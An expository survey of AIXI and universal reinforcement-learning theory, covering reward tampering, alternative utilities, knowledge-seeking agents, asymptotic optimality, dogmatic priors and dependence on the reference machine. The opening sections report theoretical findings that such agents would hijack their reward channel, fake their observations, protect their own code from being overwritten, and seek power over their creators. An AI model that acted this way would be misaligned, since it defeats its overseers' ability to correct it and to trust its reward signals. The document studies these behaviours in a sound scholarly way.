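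Hutter replied in 2012 that AIXI would probably not tamper with its reward system, because it would soon die if it did and its long-term reward would be small. He compared the tampering to taking drugs. Whether he is right depends on how much reward the agent could collect before dying, compared with what it would earn otherwise. An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 per step over 1,000 steps should still seize the reward channel if it could then survive for 501 steps at the maximum reward of 1.

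Ring and Orseau also give a reason to expect such an agent to protect itself. In another version of their model, the environment can overwrite the agent's code. In one special case, the only possible replacement is a program that always takes the same action and sets the box to give no reward. The original agent then receives a reward of 1 at exactly the steps when its code is intact, so its best behavior is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can leave its observations unaltered, so it can still detect danger.

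Legg and Hutter concede that their framework would become meaningless if the agent had complete control over its rewards. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and issues the rewards, but for simplicity they treat this system as part of the environment. That keeps the mathematics consistent but does not answer the objection, because if the reward channel is vulnerable, an agent can still raise its score by exploiting it to get the maximum reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that AIXI would eventually hijack its reward and so could not be relied on for arbitrary tasks.

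### Other things to maximize

The most direct remedy would be to replace the reward. A utility function assigns a number to a whole history, and the sum of rewards is one such function. Ring and Orseau try three others.

Their goal-seeking agent receives utility once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and it prefers to reach the goal sooner. It will use the box if faking the right observations takes fewer steps than achieving the goal. Their prediction-seeking agent receives utility for every correct prediction of its next input. It will program the box to produce a predictable sequence, so it stops making mistakes but no longer observes the rest of the world. Inputs are just as easy to predict in Schmidhuber's dark room, but an agent rewarded for compression progress would have no reason to stay there. Of the agents that Ring and Orseau compare, only a knowledge-seeking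 one, which tries to rule out as many environments as possible, has a reason not to use the box constantly.

Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. The agent first infers the most probable program for its history, weighing how well each program explains the history against its length. Some of that program's internal states may represent things the agent cannot currently observe. The utility function is defined on these states and averages over them where they are uncertain. Hibbard gives the example of his own dogs, whose happiness matters to him. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs. An agent that cared about the dogs in its model would gain nothing by feeding itself pictures of happy dogs, provided that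 the model also included the box that produced the pictures.

The proposal is less general than AIXI because a designer has to specify what the utility refers to before the agent has learned its model. The specification might be a person's name, address and photograph, which the agent has to match to some structure in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepts that the method cannot work in every environment, but he expects it to work for agents built to act in the physical world. He supports the method with two simple examples but no proof for a broad class of agents. The method also moves part of the difficulty from the reward to the model, because an agent with a poor model may be mistaken about whether the dogs are happy.

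In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalize AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, partly because they are concerned that an agent maximizing reward would seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form the rewards took. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future can change the utility only by an arbitrarily small amount.

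One of their examples shows what can go wrong otherwise. An agent can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it presses. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9, and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Pressing one step later always earns more, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing, so there is no best policy. With a finite lifetime m, as in Hutter's equation, the agent would press the button at step m.

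With this result, designers can state many more goals precisely, but they can still choose a bad one. The goal-seeking agent's utility is also a function of its history, and Ring and Orseau's argument applies to it.

### When a hypothesis stops predicting

The universal prior is a semimeasure, which loses probability when programs stop producing output. In AIXI, such a program predicts percepts up to some step and nothing afterward, so a utility function defined on whole histories must also handle histories that end early.

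The usual formula adds up the rewards received before the break and counts nothing after it. This is equivalent to moving the agent into a state where every reward is zero forever, so researchers have interpreted the missing probability as a chance of death. Subtracting 1 from each reward would leave the agent's choices unchanged if every history had the same length, since all totals would fall equally. But if histories can end early, rewards between −1 and 0 make death the best outcome, because the rewards after it are zero. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter that found suicidal behavior in agents with negative rewards.

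Wyeth and Hutter consider it just as natural to read the missing probability as ignorance. On this reading, a program that stops has failed to predict what comes next rather than predicted the agent's death, so the missing probability could belong to any continuation. The semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability. To get a single value, they use the Choquet integral, a generalization of the average that here assumes the worst continuation. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, and both readings give the same value.

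They come apart in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous. Action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a one-in-two chance that the interaction ends before the payment. Rewards count half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

If an ending means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3, because the chance of receiving each reward also halves at every step. An agent that treats endings as death prefers the safe action.

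The possible rewards here are 1 and 2, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Assigning these rewards to the missing probability adds 2/3 to the value of action 2, raising it to 4/3. An agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance therefore prefers action 2, which the other agent avoids.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, and they acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. One alternative is to redistribute the missing probability among the remaining predictions, as Solomonoff did, but they are still looking for a philosophical justification for any particular way of doing so.

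## Seeking reward and seeking information

AIXI's only goal is reward, so it seeks information only when it expects the information to increase its reward. In the example with two environments weighted 0.8 and 0.2, it tries the uncertain action if it has more than four steps left. Other agents seek information for its own sake, and some switch between seeking information and seeking reward.

### Learning the value of one's own policy

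An agent that always goes left in that example expects a reward of 0.5 at every step and receives it. Its predictions are perfect even though it does not know where it is. Something similar happens to AIXI in every computable environment. Let V(π, μ) now be the future reward that a policy π can expect in the true environment μ, given the history so far, and let V(π, M) be the future reward that the agent's own mixture M predicts. For AIXI's policy π,

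V(π, M) − V(π, μ) → 0

with probability one. *AIXIjs* calls this on-policy value convergence. It follows from the results on prediction. The mixture only has to predict the percepts that the agent's own actions bring about, and its total excess loss on those is still at most about K(μ) bits.

In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that such an agent generally does not learn the results of actions it doesn't take. An agent that always goes left can only guess what going right would bring, and its percepts will never correct that guess.

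These values usually give less weight to later rewards, so that the total over an endless life is finite. A common method multiplies the weight of a reward by a fixed factor, such as 0.99, for each step of delay, and rescales the total so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. The effective horizon is the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction of the weight. With a factor of 0.99, the next 459 steps contain 99 percent of the weight.

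### Pareto optimality and self-optimization

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike shows that every policy, even one that repeats the same action forever, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality is not evidence that an agent learns anything. If policies A and B differ, there is a first history after which they choose different actions. Some computable environment replays the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. B does worse than A in that environment, so B cannot be at least as good as A in every environment.

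A policy is self-optimizing in a class of environments if its average reward per step approaches the best possible in each of them as its lifetime grows. Hutter also proved that if such a policy exists for a class, then the policy that is optimal for a mixture of the environments in that class is self-optimizing too.

The proof uses a policy's shortfall, which is the gap between its average reward and the best possible one. The mixture-optimal policy has the highest weighted average reward, so it has the smallest weighted average shortfall. If another policy's weighted average shortfall goes to zero, the mixture-optimal policy's must too. Since no shortfall is negative and every weight is positive, its shortfall in each environment also goes to zero.

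In the two-environment example, an agent can try right once and then always take the better action. It loses at most 0.5 reward in total, which is negligible per step over a long lifetime. The mixture-optimal agent does the same when its lifetime is longer than four steps, as the theorem requires.

AIXI's own class of environments is too broad for the theorem to apply. It includes Hutter's two heaven-and-hell environments, and no policy does well in both.

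### Why AIXI stops exploring

Where mistakes can be permanent, theorists often ask only whether an agent eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. A policy is asymptotically optimal if the gap between its future reward and the best possible future reward, measured from the current history onward, goes to zero in every environment of the class. The strong version requires this with probability one. The weak version requires only that the average gap over all steps so far goes to zero, so the agent may keep making choices that lose a lot of reward if they become rare enough.

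Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. As *AIXIjs* restates the theorem, there is a computable environment in which AIXI's value is exactly 1/2 below the optimal value at every step from some point on. The same is true of the best policy for any mixture that includes all computable environments, whatever weights it gives them.

AIXI stops exploring because its estimate of its own future reward becomes increasingly accurate. Imagine an environment in which going left always gives a reward of 0.5. Going right gives nothing for a long stretch, which covers nearly all the reward the agent still cares about, and a larger share of it each time. Suppose AIXI went right infinitely often. Its true expected future reward at those steps would approach zero, and by on-policy convergence its own estimate would too. But the true environment always matches what AIXI observes,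 so its weight never falls below its starting value. Since going left gives 0.5 in that environment, AIXI's expected reward for going left is always at least half the starting weight. This eventually exceeds what AIXI expects from going right, so from some step t on it only goes left.

AIXI has made the correct choice in this environment. Now consider a second environment that is identical up to step t, but where going right after that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. As long as the agent goes left, its percepts are the same in both environments, so AIXI acts the same way and collects 0.5 per step instead of 1. The second environment is computable, so AIXI gave it some weight from the start, but too little to justify giving up reward to try going right again.

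An agent can be asymptotically optimal even if it ends up in a trap where every action earns nothing. Its gap is then zero, because no policy could do better from there. According to *AIXIjs*, an agent that doesn't know which actions lead to traps can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so much that it eventually falls into them. AIXI's caution may therefore be the better policy in environments with traps.

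### What an optimal policy reveals

AIXI can miss information that would have brought it more reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) instead calculates how much information a policy contains about an environment in which it is optimal. Each environment has n states, and the agent can take m actions in each state. The agent always sees the current state, and each combination of state and action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A policy assigns one action to each state, so there are m^n policies.

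An outside observer knows which reward the agent maximizes but nothing about the environment, and treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. Learning which policy is optimal then gives the observer exactly

n log m

bits about the environment. For 10 states and 4 actions, this is 20 bits.

To prove this, Harwood and colleagues divide the space of possible environments according to which policy is best. For any two policies, they exchange the effects of the two policies' actions in every state where the policies differ. This preserves volume and turns an environment where the first policy is best into one where the second is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the space. Environments where policies tie for best take up no volume, provided the reward is not the same in every state. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 policies, so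 learning which one is optimal leaves about a millionth of the original volume.

The result holds whether the reward is totaled over a fixed time (with minor conditions), summed with discounting, or averaged over the long run. The prior need not be uniform, as long as relabeling the actions would not change it. The other assumptions are more restrictive, because they require that policies have no memory or randomness and that the reward depend only on the state. AIXI's policy uses the whole history, and AIXI may see only part of the environment's state, so the formula does not apply to it directly.

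Twenty bits is very little compared with a full description of such an environment, which contains 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 independent probabilities. To maximize one reward, an agent needs to choose the best action in each state, but it does not need to know the probabilities that make that action best. Harwood and colleagues contrast this with earlier work showing that one can approximately reconstruct the transition probabilities from a policy that can achieve a wide range of goals.

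The 20 bits are Shannon information, an average over the observer's prior, and not a difference in Kolmogorov complexity. A policy that takes the first action in every state has a very short program, so it can contain only a few bits of algorithmic information about any environment. The observer still gains 20 bits of Shannon information on learning that the policy is optimal. Harwood and colleagues leave an algorithmic version to future work, along with the question of how much a nearly optimal policy reveals.

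Like Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, the calculation gives the same result whether the agent learned its policy or received it from a designer who knew the environment.

### Agents that seek information

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposed an agent halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Like AIXI, it chooses its actions, but its goal is to explore its world, so it needs no teacher to provide rewards. Such agents keep AIXI's mixture and way of planning, but replace the reward in each percept with a number calculated from their own beliefs.

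The entropy-seeking agent uses the Shannon surprise of the percept e,

log(1/M(e)),

where M(e) is the probability the mixture gave to e, given the history and the latest action. Before acting, the agent can only calculate the average surprise, which is the entropy of its prediction. It therefore prefers actions whose results it finds hardest to predict. A variant uses −M(e) instead of the logarithm, which keeps the value of very improbable percepts within bounds.

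Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, define an agent that seeks information gain instead, which is how far a percept moves its beliefs about which environment it is in. If w(ν) is the current weight of environment ν, the expected information gain of an action is

Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖M).

KL(ν‖M) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Here it is the number of bits by which M's loss on the next percept exceeds ν's, on average, if ν is the true environment. The sum can also be written as

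(entropy of M's prediction) − Σ w(ν) × (entropy of ν's prediction).

The subtracted part is the average surprise that would remain for someone who already knew the environment. If no environment is noisy, this part is zero, and the entropy seeker assigns each action the same value as the information seeker does.

*AIXIjs* measures the gain from a single percept as the fall in the entropy of the weights, which can be negative. If a percept changes the weights from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each, the entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1, but the gain is about 0.32 bits when measured as the divergence of the new weights from the old. The two measures have the same average over the percepts the agent expects, so they lead to the same actions.

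In the two-environment example, going left is worth no information, while going right, which identifies the environment, is worth

0.8 log(1/0.8) + 0.2 log(1/0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits.

An information seeker therefore goes right even if it has only one step left. If the program for environment B had 23 bits instead of 5, going right would be worth only about 0.00002 bits, which is still more than zero. After one step the agent knows which environment it is in and has no further preferences, so it has no reason to keep going right even in B, where going right gives a reward of 1 every time.

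The environment's complexity limits how much information the agent can gain, just as it limits a predictor's excess loss, because the true environment's weight can double at most K(μ) times, net of any halvings. Rewards have no such limit and can continue for as long as the agent runs.

### The noise trap

Suppose the agent in the example has a third action, watching a fair coin that behaves the same way in both environments. For the entropy seeker, each flip is worth 1 bit, whereas going right is worth 0.72 bits the first time and nothing afterward. Over m steps, watching the coin throughout is worth m bits, while going right first and then watching the coin is worth m − 0.28 bits. The entropy seeker therefore never goes right.

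The entropy seeker's behavior depends on how noisy the coin is. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, each flip has only 0.47 bits of entropy, so the entropy seeker goes right first and then watches the coin for the rest of its life.

The information seeker values a flip of the fair coin at 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because someone who knew the environment would be just as surprised by the result. Schmidhuber's curious agent, which is rewarded for compression progress, gets no lasting reward from coin flips either, although *AIXIjs* compares it with the entropy seeker.

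A semimeasure's probabilities can sum to less than one, and the missing probability can also mislead an entropy-seeking agent. Leike and Hutter give an example with two equally likely environments and one step to go. Action α produces a percept only one time in ten, but the percept is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Action β produces the percept 0 half the time in both. Otherwise the interaction ends. The entropy formula gives α about 0.43 bits and β 0.5 bits, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing about which environment it is in. Rescaling the predicted probabilities to sum to one fixes this, because the formula then gives α 1 bit and β 0 bits.

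In deterministic computable environments, both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal, each by its own measure of value. The information seeker has further guarantees in noisy environments. Orseau and colleagues prove that it learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, which AIXI may never do. They also show that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This fits its goal of gaining information, because a trapped agent can explore nothing else.

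Even this agent may never become certain about its environment. *AIXIjs* gives an example: the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before Tuesday can refute it, and there is a similar hypothesis for every later date.

### Experiments in a maze

The ideal agents are not computable, but *AIXIjs* compares versions that consider only a limited set of environments. These agents move around a maze on a grid of 10 by 10 tiles. One tile is a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends there. Each step spent walking between tiles subtracts 1 from the agent's total reward. Each run lasts 200 steps. To choose an action, a search program samples 600 possible futures, usually up to six steps ahead.

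The agents start with one of two sets of beliefs. In one, they know the layout of the maze but not the location of the dispenser. In the other, they also have to discover the walls, and they estimate the contents of each tile separately. The table gives the average percentage of reachable tiles that each agent had visited by the end, with the standard deviation, over 50 runs.

| Agent | Only the dispenser's location unknown | Every tile unknown |
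|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Entropy-seeking, bounded variant | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeking, Shannon surprise | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

When only the location is unknown, the information seeker's lead of about 11 points is roughly twice its standard error. Part of this lead comes from what the agents do after finding the dispenser, rather than from better search. Once the information seeker finds it, it has nothing left to learn and wanders at random, which takes it to new tiles. The entropy seekers stay on the dispenser because its irregular rewards are the only noise left in the maze.

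The comparison is clearer when every tile is unknown, because finding the dispenser reveals nothing about the other tiles. In that setting, the information seeker visited more than 90 percent of the reachable tiles in the first 100 steps. The agent that uses Shannon surprise may have scored low partly because the search program has trouble with values that have no upper limit.

In a separate test, a tile next to the starting point produced random percepts from a large set. Both entropy seekers stayed to watch it and stopped exploring, while the information seeker explored as usual.

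In one unexplained result, both entropy seekers earned more reward on average than a reward maximizer with the same beliefs when only the dispenser's location was unknown. The entropy seekers settled on the dispenser for its noise, which happened to come with the reward. Letting the reward maximizer sample 2,000 futures per decision gave a similar result. *AIXIjs* argues that a programming error is unlikely, since the agents' code differs in a single line.

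The thesis treats this as apparent evidence that the reward maximizer explores too little, but that is doubtful. An exact reward maximizer is guaranteed to earn the most reward only on average over all the dispenser locations it considers possible, and every run used the same maze with the dispenser in the same corner. The search also looked only a few steps ahead, so the experiment does not test Orseau's theorem, which concerns an agent that calculates exactly and still stops exploring.

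The reward maximizer's beliefs strongly affected how much it explored. When every tile was unknown, it sometimes found the dispenser and then left to look for others, so it saw more of the maze but collected less reward. In another experiment, it started out believing that the neighboring tiles were probably traps that would give a reward of −5 per step forever. Waiting in its corner gave −1 per step, so it never moved, although the maze contained no traps.

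*AIXIjs* also tests an agent that always acts on the simplest environment it has not yet ruled out. If the dispenser gives reward every time, a single unrewarded step on a tile rules that tile out, and this agent collected more reward than the reward maximizer in a maze where one of the simplest hypotheses was true. With a dispenser that gives reward three times in four, the agent went to the first tile on its list and stayed there for the whole run, because unrewarded steps made it less likely that the dispenser was there but could not rule it out.

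### Alternating between the two goals

Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp maximizes reward but explores in bursts. At each decision, it calculates the expected information gain of the best information-seeking policy over the effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold ε, the agent follows that policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the reward-maximizing policy and checks again. The threshold falls toward zero over time, so even a small amount of available information eventually sets off a burst.

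In the version of the example where B's program has 23 bits, a pure reward maximizer never goes right if each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.99, because B is too improbable. BayesExp goes right once its threshold drops below the available 0.00002 bits. If the threshold at step t is 1/√t, this takes about 2.4 billion steps, so an asymptotic guarantee can take a very long time to have any effect.

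BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including noisy ones. In outline, the proof Leike and Hutter describe first considers the steps on which the agent seeks reward. The agent takes such a step only when little information is available within its horizon, so no unexplored alternative can be much better, and its reward policy performs nearly as well as the best possible one.

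The proof also has to show that exploration takes up a vanishing share of the agent's time. Roughly, if the agent can gain at most I bits in total and each burst of exploration yields at least about ε bits, there are at most about I/ε bursts. Each burst lasts for the horizon of H steps, so together they take up at most about I × H/ε steps. As a share of the t steps so far, this goes to zero if H/(tε) does, which is the condition Leike and Hutter impose.

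A fixed discount factor such as 0.99 meets this condition if the threshold falls slowly enough. The condition fails if the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age or faster, and then no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal. Such an agent would have to spend a substantial share of its life on each serious test of an alternative.

Thompson sampling explores without calculating information gain. The agent picks one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights, acts for an effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Leike proves that the expected gap between this agent's future reward and the best possible one goes to zero. If the environment always allows recovery from mistakes, the agent's total lost reward also grows more slowly than time.

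Thompson sampling did poorly in the *AIXIjs* maze, where none of 50 runs found the dispenser in the first 50 steps. The agent committed to one guess for 10 to 15 steps at a time, although four steps on a tile without reward are enough to be more than 99 percent sure that the dispenser is elsewhere. A shorter commitment would have wasted less time, but the search program planned only as many steps ahead as the commitment lasted, so it would have missed distant tiles.

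Until 2019, no one knew whether any policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments with noise. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents one that is, provided the agent's horizon is bounded. The agent, called Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), decides at random whether to explore, and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in.

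## Dependence on the reference machine

Every measure discussed so far depends on the choice of reference machine. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant (the invariance theorem), but that constant can be larger than the amount of learning being measured.

Suppose a string's complexity never differs by more than 500 bits between two machines, with or without an additional input. On one machine, y has a complexity of 2,000 bits, or 1,950 bits given x, so an agent that observes x gains 50 bits about y. On the other machine, both figures could be 1,600 bits, and the agent would gain nothing. A gain is the difference between two complexities, and changing machines can shift them by up to 500 bits each in opposite directions. A gain on one machine therefore guarantees a gain on the other only if it exceeds 1,000 bits.

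### A one-bit program for a chosen string

Kolmogorov guessed that the constant is some hundreds of bits for reasonable machines. The theorem also covers unreasonable machines, for which the constant has no upper limit. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example that starts from an ordinary universal machine and a string s of a million coin flips. A new machine outputs s if its program is 0, and if the program begins with 1, it runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine.

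The new machine is universal, because any program for the ordinary machine works on it with a 1 added in front. No string's complexity rises by more than one bit, but the complexity of s falls from about a million bits to one. The ordinary machine needs a copy of s to imitate the new machine, so the constant in the invariance theorem is about a million bits. If both machines are given coin flips as input, the ordinary machine outputs s with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), while the new machine outputs it more than half the time.

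A universal machine can give a one-bit program to only one string. In a self-delimiting code, a one-bit program takes up half of the code space, so two of them would leave no room for any other program. On every machine, most strings have no short program, but the choice of machine determines which strings have one.

The same trick can create a gain between unrelated strings. Let x and y be separate records of a million coin flips, and let the program 0 output y only when the machine also receives x as input. On this machine K(y) is still about a million bits, but K(y|x) is one bit, so x appears to contain almost all the information in y.

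### Dogmatic priors

A predictor using Müller's machine initially gives s a probability above one half, but on any other data its total loss is at most one bit higher than on the ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no comparable protection. For any computable policy π, they construct a "dogmatic prior", a universal prior under which AIXI follows π for as long as it expects π to earn more than some small amount ε.

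The construction starts from any universal prior M and adds one environment, ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that M gives them. The first time the agent does anything else, ν sends it to hell, where every reward is 0 forever. A program can approximate ν from below, since it can do so for M and can compute π, so ν is a legitimate hypothesis. The new prior is

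M′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) M.

It is still universal because every environment keeps a positive weight, although the weights inherited from M are smaller by a factor of ε/2.

ν and M give each percept the same probability as long as the agent follows π, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio between them. The share of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) and that of M at ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99 percent sure that leaving π means hell, however long it lives.

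Future reward is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. By assumption, the expected reward from following π is greater than ε. Departing from π yields no reward in ν and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore keeps following π and never makes the one observation that could refute ν.

In the earlier example with two environments, going left always earned 0.5, and AIXI tried going right if it had more than four steps remaining. If its prior is instead dogmatic about going left, with ε = 0.01, then over ten steps staying left is still worth 5, but trying right is worth only about 0.06. Having more steps doesn't make trying right worthwhile, because hell lasts longer too. Over m steps, trying right is worth at most about 0.006m, compared with 0.5m for staying left.

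Leike and Hutter show how this affects AIXI in familiar tasks. If the reward is 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and π predicts only every third bit correctly, AIXI can get stuck with an average reward of 1/3, which is worse than random guessing. If it has to choose among slot machines, it can get stuck forever on any machine that pays something. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this problem in the prediction task because a threat about later rewards doesn't affect it. The optimal agent also does well, whatever its prior, in environments where it sees the current state and can always return to any state, provided that its effective horizon grows without limit.

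More generally, for any computable policy there is a universal prior that makes AIXI earn almost exactly what that policy earns in every environment. Discounting makes the rewards after some step k negligible, and there are only finitely many histories of up to k steps. A small enough ε therefore makes AIXI follow the policy in all of them. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the result holds for every policy, because a finite table can list all of a policy's actions, which makes it computable.

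In his thesis, Leike adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not include a mixture like the prior M, so the problem does not require an environment that, like ν, contains a copy of the whole prior. His prior gives each environment much less weight than a second environment that behaves identically while the agent follows π but penalizes any departure from it.

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior gives AIXI no reason to prefer one policy over another. Its reference machine is designed for an agent with two possible actions and a lifetime of m steps. The machine uses the first m bits of its program as a key, which determines whether each of the agent's actions is flipped or kept before the rest of the program receives it. Because the key is random, the actions the program receives are equally random whatever the agent does. All policies therefore have the same expected reward,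 and AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties.

### What remains of optimality

The definition of Pareto optimality contains no weights, so it does not depend on the reference machine. However, every policy is Pareto optimal, as proved earlier. The proof uses only environments with finitely many states, so the same is true in classes much smaller than the class of all computable environments.

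Leike and Hutter show that Legg and Hutter's intelligence score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the agent and the score use the same machine. If AIXI instead uses a prior that is dogmatic about a very bad policy, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

Changing the reference machine used in the score, while keeping AIXI fixed, can also make AIXI score badly. One such change gives 99.9 percent of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven, and multiplies the original weights of all environments by 0.001. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. This change lengthens the program for every other environment by only about 10 bits. Another choice of machine gives a policy of doing nothing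 a nearly maximal intelligence score.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, with no remaining optimality property that is both nontrivial and independent of the reference machine. Their result concerns what universality alone guarantees, so it does not imply that an agent built on an ordinary programming language will be dogmatic.

### Waiting for more data

A common reply is that the constant matters less as data accumulate. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, concede that for a short sequence one can choose a machine that predicts any continuation. As the sequence grows, the predictions from different machines converge. This is a good reply for prediction, because a constant of 500 bits spread over a million symbols is only 0.0005 bits per symbol.

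The invariance theorem is less useful for measuring what the learner has learned, because that amount does not grow with the data. If K(μ), the complexity of the source, is 100 bits on one machine, it may be 600 on another, and both values stay the same however long the sequence becomes. The difference between machines therefore shrinks relative to the length of the data but not relative to K(μ).

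The reply also assumes that the learner uses the universal prior itself. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, accepts that different universal priors converge but argues that their computable approximations do not always converge. A learner that has to use an approximation therefore cannot rely on more data to remove the effect of the choice of machine.

More time doesn't help a dogmatic AIXI, because all its data come from following π. It would have to depart from π to get different data, as BayesExp, the agent that explores in bursts, eventually does. With ε = 0.01, a departure can reveal up to about 0.08 bits about whether hell is real, which eventually sets off a burst. BayesExp is guaranteed to be weakly asymptotically optimal on every reference machine. But to achieve this, it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be disastrous, so Leike and Hutter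 doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good criterion.

### The search for a natural machine

One might instead rule out contrived machines. In 2009 Hutter said that formally identifying natural universal machines was the most important open problem on his list and probably the hardest.

Müller tried to remove the dependence on the reference machine by using the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. In his example, an unnatural machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the unnatural one. He uses this difference to define a random walk between machines. After a universal machine has read one bit, its response to the remaining bits defines another machine. Feeding in random bits therefore leads from machine to machine, and Müller restricts the walk to universal ones. If the walk spent a definite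 share of its time at each machine in the long run, that share could serve as the machine's weight. Averaging over all machines with these weights would give every string a probability that didn't depend on any particular machine.

Müller proves that no such shares exist. His proof uses a sequence of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, where Mᵢ reads i bits. If the bits are all zeros, Mᵢ becomes an ordinary machine, and otherwise it becomes the next machine in the sequence. The chances of moving to the next machine are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and their product is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at M₁ has at least about a 29 percent chance of never returning. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

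The method works for some smaller families of machines. In one, a particular pattern of bits resets every machine to the same universal machine, so the walk keeps returning there. But the resulting weights depend on the choice of pattern and universal machine. Müller also proves that no family can be the uniquely natural one, because applying the same computable permutation of strings to the outputs of every machine in a working family produces another family that works equally well.

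Müller interprets the relabeling as a choice of names. For example, a description of the state of a box of gas can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and can use various data formats. The same physical state may have a different complexity under each encoding. He concludes that every attempt to eliminate the constants must fail because it will face the same ambiguity.

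His theorems cover only the random walk, and he argues for the wider conclusion by analogy. One could object that swapping positions and velocities takes a short program, so it changes K only slightly. The relabelings that change K a lot are complicated, such as a rule that exchanges the million coin flips for a single zero. But excluding complicated relabelings requires a prior standard of complexity, which itself needs a reference machine.

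Leike and Hutter consider a weaker requirement, that a candidate machine and some agreed ordinary machine U can imitate each other with short programs. They admit that this only moves the problem to the choice of U. The table gives their approximate upper bounds, in bits, on the lengths of these programs for the machines behind their two priors. K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U.

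| Machine | To imitate it on U | To imitate U on it |
|---|---|---|
| One-bit program for s | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Indifference prior, lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior for policy π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log(1/ε), rounded up |

The requirement excludes Müller's machine and, for any long lifetime, the indifference prior, but it still allows a dogmatic prior for a simple policy. If π is the policy of doing nothing and ε is 1/1,024, the dogmatic machine needs 10 bits to imitate U, and K(π) and K(ε) add little to the program U needs to imitate the dogmatic machine. A constant that would be negligible in almost any other application can therefore determine everything AIXI does.

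### Complexity relative to what an observer has

Others accept the dependence and use it. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) argues that an agent should not be entirely unbiased, and recommends choosing a machine that supplies prior information and so reduces the amount of training data needed. Rathmanner and Hutter get a similar effect by placing existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, before the data. The combined sequence is then long even if the new data are short, so the choice of machine affects the predictions less.

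Ebtekar and colleagues make this background part of the definition, as the q in their regret theorem. For example, q might hold local files and a snapshot of the internet. They call the reference machine together with q an information vantage point. A string is accessible from a vantage point if a short program can retrieve or compute it there, and their bias toward short programs is a preference for accessible strings.

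This reduces the effect of switching machines. If q contains an interpreter for another machine, a program can give the interpreter's address instead of including it. An address among a million files takes about 29 bits in self-delimiting form, and the instructions to fetch and run the file add a constant. If two machines have access to each other's interpreters, the complexities they assign might then differ by only a few dozen bits, even if the interpreters are enormous.

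In Müller's example, whether s should have a short program depends on what the observer already has. Someone who has the million coin flips on file can retrieve them with a few dozen bits, so a short program for s is appropriate. Someone who has never seen them needs about a million bits to specify s, and a machine that outputs s on command contains information that this observer lacks.

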